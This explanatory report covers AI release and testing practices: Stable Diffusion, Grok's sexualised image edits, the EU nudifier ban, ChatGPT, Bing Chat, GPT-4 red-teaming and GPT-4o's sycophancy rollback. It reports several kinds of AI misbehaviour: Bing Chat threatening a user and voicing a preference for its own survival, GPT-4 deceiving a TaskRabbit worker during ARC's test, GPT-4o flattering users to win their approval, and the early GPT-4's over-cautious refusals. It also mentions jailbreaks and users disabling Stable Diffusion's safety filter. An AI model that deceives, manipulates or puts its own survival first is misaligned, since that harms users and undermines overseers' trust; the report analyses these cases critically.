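According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the openly released software package included a classifier that removed unwanted images, and the licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use. However, users could adjust the classifier or switch it off. A licence also does little to restrain an anonymous person making fake nudes at home, though it may restrain a company that fears being sued.

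### The case for releasing Stable Diffusion openly

Stable Diffusion's supporters had good reasons for wanting it released publicly. It ran on an ordinary computer whose graphics card had less than 10 GB of memory, so people could make pictures without paying OpenAI or accepting its rules about subjects. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, welcomed the access for scientific research. Open release also keeps a few large companies from deciding alone who may use the technology and for what. Solaiman identifies this as one of the main arguments for access in general.

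The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* criticised OpenAI more directly. It accepted that OpenAI had to go slowly because it came first, but argued that Stable Diffusion and its hosted rival Midjourney had proved that the closed test lasted too long. The article ranked openness above tight control but below safety, and said Stability AI had taken safety seriously by working with ethics and legal teams on the licence.

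A few weeks were too short to prove that, and 4chan users had already provided a counterexample. In the following years, people trained and shared thousands of modified image models made to depict particular individuals. The argument from art and research still has force, because many people used Stable Diffusion for harmless things they couldn't have done otherwise, but it doesn't answer the objection that the people shown in the fake nudes got none of those benefits.

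### What remained of DALL-E 2's caution

Stable Diffusion greatly reduced the protection that OpenAI's rules could offer. After its release on 22 August, anyone whose request DALL-E 2 refused could download a model that would produce the image. OpenAI's preview had started in April, between four and five months earlier. Better filters on OpenAI's servers had no effect on a model running on someone else's computer, so the delay could have helped there only if people outside OpenAI had used it to prepare, for example by changing the law or setting up ways to get fake images taken down.

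The preview may even have shortened the head start by showing competitors what was possible. OpenAI warned in its risk document that demonstrating the technology could motivate others to invest in it. When Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion, it listed DALL-E 2 among the models it had drawn insights from.

OpenAI ended its waiting list in September, the month after Stable Diffusion's open release, and credited improved safeguards. Brundage's remark in the spring suggests that competition also influenced the company, though the timing alone can't show how much.

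OpenAI's caution still had some value, because DALL-E 2 refused to make fake nudes and was easier to use than Stable Diffusion. It needed only an account, while running Stable Diffusion took suitable hardware and some patience. OpenAI could also keep adding protections. For the next version, its *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that check users' messages, and blocklists. Three years later, Grok was also easy to use but lacked adequate protections.

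### Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit pictures of people in response to requests such as "put her in a bikini". Musk, who owns X, joined in at first and reposted images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Users did not have to join a waiting list or install software, and they did not need a paid account until 9 January 2026. Both the photographs and the audience for the edited versions were already on X.

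The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. It estimated that about 23,000 sexualised images appeared to show children, one every 41 seconds. One was a schoolgirl's selfie, taken before school, that Grok altered to put her in a bikini.

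Because the sample is so large, chance could shift the total of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, so its margin of error is proportionally wider, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors would add to the uncertainty in both figures.

The definition of "sexualised" makes a bigger difference to the count. CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented. The 3 million may therefore include willing adults and people who were already in swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, citing the New York Times and CCDH, gives a narrower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised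 images of women in nine days. Nobody knows how many of these pictures showed a real person who had not agreed. If only one in ten of CCDH's total did, Grok made 300,000 such images in a week and a half.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. This meant fewer people could use it and those who did were easier to trace, but paying for a subscription does not show what a person intends to do. Further limits followed after the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). X added technical blocks on 14 January, though Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing people. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to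 research* (Gilmour, 2026) reported that the British government was still pressing X on 22 January to "ensure full compliance with UK law". CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample remained accessible after the restrictions.

### Would a restricted stage have revealed the problem?

Almost any test would have produced such images. If two thirds of outputs are sexualised, a tester who looks at ten typical ones is almost certain to see at least one. Sexualised images of children, at about one in 200 outputs, would take about 600 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. By comparison, a rare fault can take hundreds of thousands of conversations to find.

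The calculation assumes that testers make the same requests as the public, which hand-picked users like DALL-E 2's would not have done. Red-teamers could have avoided this problem by typing the bikini request themselves. A small private preview might have shown that the model could fulfil the request, but not how popular it would become on X, where people saw and copied each other's requests.

The ability was already publicly known, though. OpenAI had blocked uploads of realistic faces in 2022 because of the risk of deepfakes, and 4chan users had started making nude images of celebrities within days of getting Stable Diffusion. Musk had seen the bikini pictures and reposted some. Whatever testing xAI did before launch, the evidence was public on X by 29 December at the latest, 11 days before the first restriction.

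No one was willing to act on the result. A private test would have given xAI the same sort of pictures without the criticism from governments, but the stronger restrictions came only after that criticism. A report from testers seems unlikely to have had the same effect.

A restricted stage would have reduced the harm even if xAI had learned nothing from it. At the same 65% rate, a cap of 10,000 images a day would have limited the feature to about 71,500 sexualised images in 11 days, instead of 3 million. That is still many, so a cap would have been a poor substitute for blocking the requests. xAI could block them at any time because it hosted the model, an option that Stability AI gave up in 2022.

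### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union has since tried to require action on this danger. In June 2026 the European Parliament announced approval of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which alter photographs to make people appear undressed (*AI Act*, 2026). The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and has applied since 2 December, nearly eleven months after X's January restrictions.

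The EU's ban on AI "nudify" apps covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, nobody may put an AI system that generates such material on the market or use one to make it. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

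Developers may put a system on the EU market only if it has adequate technical measures to prevent such images, including safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The European Commission also expects measures such as training models to refuse. In effect, the law makes one pre-release check a legal requirement. However, it may not cover everything that caused the outcry over Grok. Under the wording Faisal gives, a picture of an adult in a bikini would not obviously count, since it shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity.

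On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries, Mantzarlis (2026) reported with Benjamin Shultz in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The two uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only check was a box that users ticked to say they had consent. The researchers found "no meaningful guardrails", but because the woman did not exist, the test couldn't show whether any site would have refused a recognisable person.

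NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that the ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. One site, under Estonian law, appeared to be down. The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they were keeping such tools from spreading, and Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to its Green party, Grüne (2026). A check on the first day can't show how well the law will work, but companies and governments had known the date for months.

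Open-weight models are harder to regulate. In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urged the EU in *Targeted and Ignored* to extend the ban to the misuse of these models and to "gateway" sites, which place links to nudifiers beside a named person's biography or portrait. They had searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and connected 46 women and four men with deepfake pornography. Eight of the women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Most of the 50 politicians were connected only by other evidence, such as a gateway page or an old search result. The researchers also wanted legal duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. These could put commercial nudifier sites out of business but would do little to stop someone from running a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion at home.

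## How ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 were tested before and after release

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022. In early February 2023 Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model it had tested for about six months. All three products generated text using OpenAI's models, so they are easier to compare than the image generators.

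| | ChatGPT | Bing Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access began | 30 November 2022 | Early February 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| First users | Anyone, free of charge | People on a waiting list, in 169 countries | Developers, and subscribers paying $20 a month |
| Earlier testing | OpenAI's own work, drawing on earlier models | Trials of an earlier chatbot in India from late 2020 | More than 50 outside experts from August 2022 |
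| Known faults | Invented facts, some harmful answers | Hostile replies, mostly in long conversations | Invented facts, jailbreaks |

### ChatGPT's "research preview"

ChatGPT used a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. To make it conversational, OpenAI hired people to write sample dialogues and rank replies, then trained the model towards the replies they preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

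In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, changed its answer when a user rephrased the question, and followed harmful instructions. OpenAI mentioned no outside testers. It asked users to report problems, offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for good reports, and hoped to hear about "issues that we are not already aware of".

OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a "research preview", but anyone could join, so in practice it was a general release. According to Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI staff saw it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology and a way to fix flaws with the public's help. Willison (2023) quotes reporting that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days. Many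 employees not directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch.

DALL-E 2, which had a waiting list, took about five months to reach 1.5 million users. A waiting list would have let OpenAI limit the size of ChatGPT's first group of users, even if its forecast was wrong. Without one, a chatbot with known faults had at least ten times as many users as anyone had bet on.

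More testing would probably not have prevented OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's popularity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it", as Willison (2025) recalls. OpenAI knew roughly what ChatGPT could do, but it could only learn how much people would want it by releasing it in some form.

### What earlier trials of Bing's chatbot had shown

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. Mollman (2023) recounts in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that the chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, its reply included "No one will listen to you or believe you" and "You are irrelevant and doomed."

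Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. But they closely resemble the ones that made the news in February, and Gupta posted them more than two months before Bing Chat launched. Ben Schmidt, the information designer who found the thread, wrote that Microsoft's representative had "no idea what's going on".

Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review frontier models before their first release. That review should have covered such trials too. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that version contained the unreleased GPT-4, according to the NZ Herald. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers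 saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this at the time.

The New Yorker sided with Kokotajlo in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews and a review of internal documents. According to the summary in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users without their knowledge and against OpenAI's advice. It is still unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an older model.

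Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when Fortune asked, so explaining why the exchange didn't stop the launch takes some guesswork. The complaint may never have got past the support desk, or the Bing team may have assumed that an older model's behaviour was a poor guide to a newer one's. But Microsoft said in February that insights from India had informed its work on the preview, so somebody there had looked at the results. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. It is therefore unlikely that Microsoft went ahead only because it didn't know about the problems.

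Competition is the best-documented motive. In *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, Mims (2023) reports that Sarah Bird, a leader of Microsoft's responsible AI team, said the company's leaders felt "enormous urgency" to bring the technology to market first. She explained that others were working on similar products and might build them less responsibly.

### Bing Chat's limited preview

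Microsoft's *Experience Guide* (2023) encouraged preview users to report bugs. After a week, 71% of ratings on the AI-written answers were positive, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*.

That average gave little indication of how bad the worst conversations were. In a long exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, Bing Chat wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. Another user posted screenshots in which it wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's if it had to pick one.

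Microsoft gave two explanations. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing Chat could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone, and could become provocative if the user was. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never encounter it.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This seems too strong. Suppose one public conversation in 1,000 runs past 15 questions, and one in 100 of those turns hostile. Then one conversation in 100,000 turns hostile, and testers would need about 300,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. They would need only about 300 if they deliberately kept every conversation going past 15 questions, but even a million single-question tests would never produce a hostile one.

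Testers would have needed to think of trying long conversations. Microsoft wrote that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use it hadn't fully envisioned, and that a few sessions had lasted two hours. The preview was useful for learning this, but a complaint from the Indian trial had already shown that the chatbot could become hostile to a user who argued with it. Microsoft could have followed up that complaint before giving the product to anyone else.

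### The caps on conversation length

Microsoft responded within days. It limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. A turn is one question and its answer. When asked about Sydney or its feelings, the chatbot now said it preferred not to continue the conversation.

Microsoft soon raised Bing Chat's limit to six turns per conversation. It said it planned to raise the limit further and to let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. By September 2023 the limit was 30, and Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft wrote that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", as Search Engine Roundtable reported.

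The first cap was a sensible emergency measure. It kept conversations well below the length at which the trouble usually began, though it did not fix the model. The later limit was twice that length, so Microsoft presumably trusted its other changes by then. But if Parakhin was right that almost nobody reached the new limit, ordinary use no longer provided much evidence about very long conversations.

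Microsoft kept adding users while it made these changes. More than a million people had access two weeks after the launch, and the company announced versions for Skype and phones. By mid-March, about five weeks after the preview began, it had opened Bing Chat to everyone, according to Fortune (2023).

Gupta's complaint on a support forum produced no visible change in nearly three months, but the first cap came within days of a front-page story and similar exchanges. Publicity seems to have prompted a change where a report of the fault had not, as with Grok's image editing later.

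### What more than 50 experts found in GPT-4

The new Bing was already running a version of GPT-4 customised for search, so a million people had access to one form of the model while OpenAI was still preparing its own. The six months of testing before GPT-4's release delayed only OpenAI's version.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The system card, the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), says the company recruited more than 50 outside experts to red-team the model, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. Many of them used an early version with few safeguards, so they could see what the model could do before OpenAI trained it to refuse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) points out that outside researchers had mostly tried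 to get dangerous information from ChatGPT with its safeguards in place.

To test GPT-4 on weapons, the experts gave it and ordinary search engines the same questions. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research, mainly by gathering public information that was hard to find and explaining it to non-experts. It was often vague or wrong, especially about multi-step procedures, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. It could explain security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. It wrote convincing phishing emails when given background on the target.

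One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, finding molecules and checking suppliers, which let it do more than it could alone. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used the tools to find similar compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, a harmless compound, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

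The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down, and found that it could not. In one exercise, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

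ARC's overall result gives only limited reassurance, because its staff could not retrain the model for the task and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the released model with that retraining.

The choice of testers limited the findings too. OpenAI said most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and its selection probably favoured dangers academics and AI companies already worried about. There were exceptions, such as Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher who tested for gender, racial and religious bias in English and Farsi (Financial Times, 2023).

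### What OpenAI changed and how much it helped

OpenAI used the experts' findings to write new training examples, such as requests for dangerous chemicals that the model should refuse. It also used a separate copy of GPT-4 and a written rubric to classify each of the model's replies as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or an acceptable answer. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and giving helpful answers to harmless ones.

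The early version of GPT-4 was also too cautious. It refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version advised against smoking and then listed some places to buy them.

OpenAI published several comparisons with GPT-3.5:

| Measure | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|
| Tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content | 82% lower |
| Handling of sensitive requests, such as medical advice, in line with policy | 29% more often |
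| Toxic text when continuing snippets from the web | 0.73%, against 6.48% |
| Score on an internal test of factual accuracy | 19 percentage points higher |

These improvements are large, but they come from comparing two different models, so they don't show how much is due to the six months of safety work and how much to GPT-4 being a better model. The clearest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Before RLHF, GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's work on invented facts raised accuracy from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

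An 82% reduction leaves 18% of the bad answers, so their number would return to its original level if requests for disallowed content became about 5.6 times as common. OpenAI's measurements and safeguards were mostly in English and reflected an American point of view, and the company had not thoroughly tested them in other languages.

OpenAI's launch announcement presented the accuracy result as a 40% increase in factual responses. If this figure and the 19-point gain come from the same test, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so GPT-4 was still wrong about a third of the time on questions that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult.

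OpenAI released GPT-4 knowing that it still invented facts, wrote insecure code and gave in to jailbreaks, and planned to catch misuse by monitoring accounts. The system card includes examples of the jailbreaks. It also shows the launch version failing without a jailbreak. When asked to express hatred of Jews in a way that Twitter would not remove, the model wrote a polite statement of dislike for people who follow Judaism.

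Some testers worried more about what OpenAI would add later. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who had tested GPT-4, asked the Financial Times what would happen "if we give it access to the internet". OpenAI said it had tested plug-ins that do this before launching them. One round of pre-release testing isn't enough for a hosted model, because its developer can connect it to new tools at any time.

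### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learns from how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of the argument for this approach, which depends on how AI will progress. If progress is gradual, the best way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system", so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." If a dangerous system were instead going to appear suddenly, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

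OpenAI says the main benefits of gradual releases are that society has time to adapt and that real use reveals risks that theory and laboratory tests miss. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that "showing these tools to the world early, while still somewhat broken" was critical to getting enough input. In *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*, he expressed "zero regrets" about ChatGPT and described its release as a public service. He said the alternative would have been to keep building in private for another five years.

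ChatGPT provides good evidence for the second benefit. OpenAI collected answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts. It also took training examples from users' requests, with their consent. Together, these answers and requests covered a much wider range than a panel of 50 experts could have supplied.

The evidence for gradual adaptation is weaker. ChatGPT was a small advance in capability, but it greatly increased the number of people using these models, and schools and employers had to deal with those users without notice. The argument for small steps supports limiting increases in both capability and number of users, which a waiting list would have done better than an open launch. OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT's release "a Rorschach test", because people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump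 saw a setback for safety.

### Consent, competition and complaints

Many critics objected that the public had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Mims called users "guinea pigs". Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared the approach to putting a possible carcinogen in drinking water to see what happened. Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after they first encounter a new idea, so they may keep believing a chatbot's false answer even if the company corrects the model a week later.

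The comparison is unfair in one respect, because OpenAI published a list of ChatGPT's faults and nobody had to use the chatbot. It fits the Indian users better, if they really were using GPT-4 without knowing it. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, complained that AI had no standards to meet before release, as new drugs and vehicles do.

Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, was more relaxed. He expected chatbots to cause a lot of harm and thought it better for people to know it was coming. He also preferred that Microsoft run the experiment rather than a startup, because Microsoft would fix things "when the press cycle gets really bad". That happened with Bing Chat, but it does little to help people whose complaints get no press coverage.

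The second objection is that these releases started a race. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, accused Microsoft of forcing Google to abandon its caution to keep up. Lambert pointed out that early release also gave OpenAI and Microsoft a large number of real conversations to train on, while competitors had to pay for worse data. The same feedback therefore makes a product both safer and more competitive, and a company that waits falls behind on both.

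Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with strong track records how different launch plans would affect the pace of competition among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow competition, and so would a quieter launch. OpenAI published the prediction in the system card but released the model without the additional delay. In March 2023, critics responded with an open letter calling for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4.

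Bird's reply that somebody less responsible might get there first has some merit, because other companies would still have been building chatbots if Microsoft had waited. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them will wait.

The third objection is that a user's thumbs-down goes to the company, which can look for patterns across millions of reports, while the people affected see only their own conversations. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that a democratic approach to AI needs a way for members of the public to raise problems collectively after release. Its reason is that consent means little if people cannot withdraw it once they see how a system behaves.

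Schmidt could find Gupta's complaint, and journalists could ask Microsoft about it, only because Gupta had posted it on a public forum. If Gupta had clicked a feedback button instead, outsiders would probably never have known that anyone had seen the problem before the launch. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, and Willison (2023) now links to an archived copy.

Public reporting can do harm, which people who raise this objection tend to overlook. Posting a working jailbreak helps attackers as well as users, so companies have good reasons to fix such faults before discussing them. Those reasons don't apply to a chatbot that insults people, because publishing the complaint would have harmed only Microsoft.

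### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment but attaches more conditions to it than in 2022. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that society has to understand and absorb each new level of ability, because "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers "one of the most important things we've figured out".

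He also says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work", and says it may have to give users less freedom in exchange for more resilience. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it might limit some future models to trusted users, or release only a model's outputs. It has not said what findings would trigger any of these steps.

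In its 2026 principles, OpenAI also leaves more of the work to others. For example, it wants society-wide defences against engineered pathogens and help securing important software. Euronews (2026) described the document's requests to society as vague, but they do follow from OpenAI's argument about giving society time to adapt.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes a smaller version of the same experiment, in which the company gave some of its own staff a model designed to work on tasks for long periods. According to OpenAI, the staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This supports OpenAI's claim that real use reveals things a standard set of tests does not. It also weakens the case for learning from real use in public, because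 the users who found these failures were OpenAI's own employees.

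## The faults that tests of GPT-4o missed in 2025

A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them even when that is bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that such a model pursues human approval above all else, and may learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of giving better answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. User feedback, which had helped OpenAI train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, had helped make GPT-4o worse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed by a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

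### How users' ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI updates a model by testing many small changes to its training separately, then combining them into one new version. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals together score each reply. Some signals give higher scores to correct or safe answers, and others to answers that users like.

The April update combined fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

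A made-up example shows how this can happen. The other signals score an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the honest reply's advantage is $2(1-w)-3w = 2-5w$, so training favours honesty when $w$ is below 40% and flattery when it is above. Two changes that each moved 25% of the total weight to users' ratings would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise $w$ from zero to 50%. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

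### What the checks measured

The update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, which use a fixed set of requests before any user sees the model | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
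| Hands-on testing by staff, known as "vibe checks" | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with other users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users liked it |

OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so a personality update probably got none.

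The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the choice in more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. One version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise.

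Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but then the reviewers would not have known about a problem that the company's own specialists were discussing.

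OpenAI released HH because trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight, because a company that held back an update whenever testers felt vaguely uneasy would release very little, and these testers had no figure to weigh against the trial's results.

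They could have produced one with little work, though. If the update had doubled the share of flattering replies from 10% to 20%, reviewers would have needed to read only about 200 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When someone mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea "has potential".

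By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The quick withdrawal therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a version that had a milder form of the same fault.

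### Why trial users had approved

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's written rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. The user trial could not make up for this because it measured approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

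A trial like this can still catch crashes, slow replies or a collapse in quality. *Experimentation in Generative AI*, by Akinci and Chiu, describes how a rollout in Microsoft's software business can start with just a few thousand samples. That stage is meant to check whether a feature works as expected, not to decide whether to ship it, but OpenAI used its small trial to make that decision.

It is harder to explain why the public objected within hours to a version that trial users had enjoyed. People in a trial judge their own conversations, where a compliment may seem deserved. After the release, users could post screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have still liked HH. If so, even a long trial might have produced good ratings.

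### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to the opinions of hands-on testers, and announce even subtle updates. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when nobody could measure them exactly. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and give feedback.

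The first promise produced results within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. This time, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in an early user trial, where sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline result may slightly overstate the improvement, but the drop in real conversations supports it.

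Later reports are less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contain no sycophancy score, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test, but outsiders can't see whether newer models have become more sycophantic again. Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the GPT-5.3 card mentions an alpha phase. OpenAI does now announce small changes, such as the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant's response style listed in its *Model release notes*.

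It is more doubtful that bad behaviour now blocks a launch. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in offline tests, but OpenAI released it anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during trials with users. The company gave the same reason in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which reported a statistically significant decline in performance on self-harm. These trials at least counted harmful replies instead of users' approval, which is an improvement on April 2025.

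But small trials give imprecise estimates of how often rare events occur, as OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card's warning of "wide error bars". Suppose one group of trial users receives $\lambda$ harmful replies from the old model, and an equally large group receives $1.5\lambda$ from the new one. The difference is $0.5\lambda$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{2.5\lambda}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the trial must be large enough for the old model to give about 78 harmful replies ($\lambda \approx 78$).

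OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If the old model mishandled 2% of those, it would give ten harmful replies per million messages. A trial comparing it with a new model would need nearly 8 million messages from each group of users to reliably detect a 50% increase in that rate.

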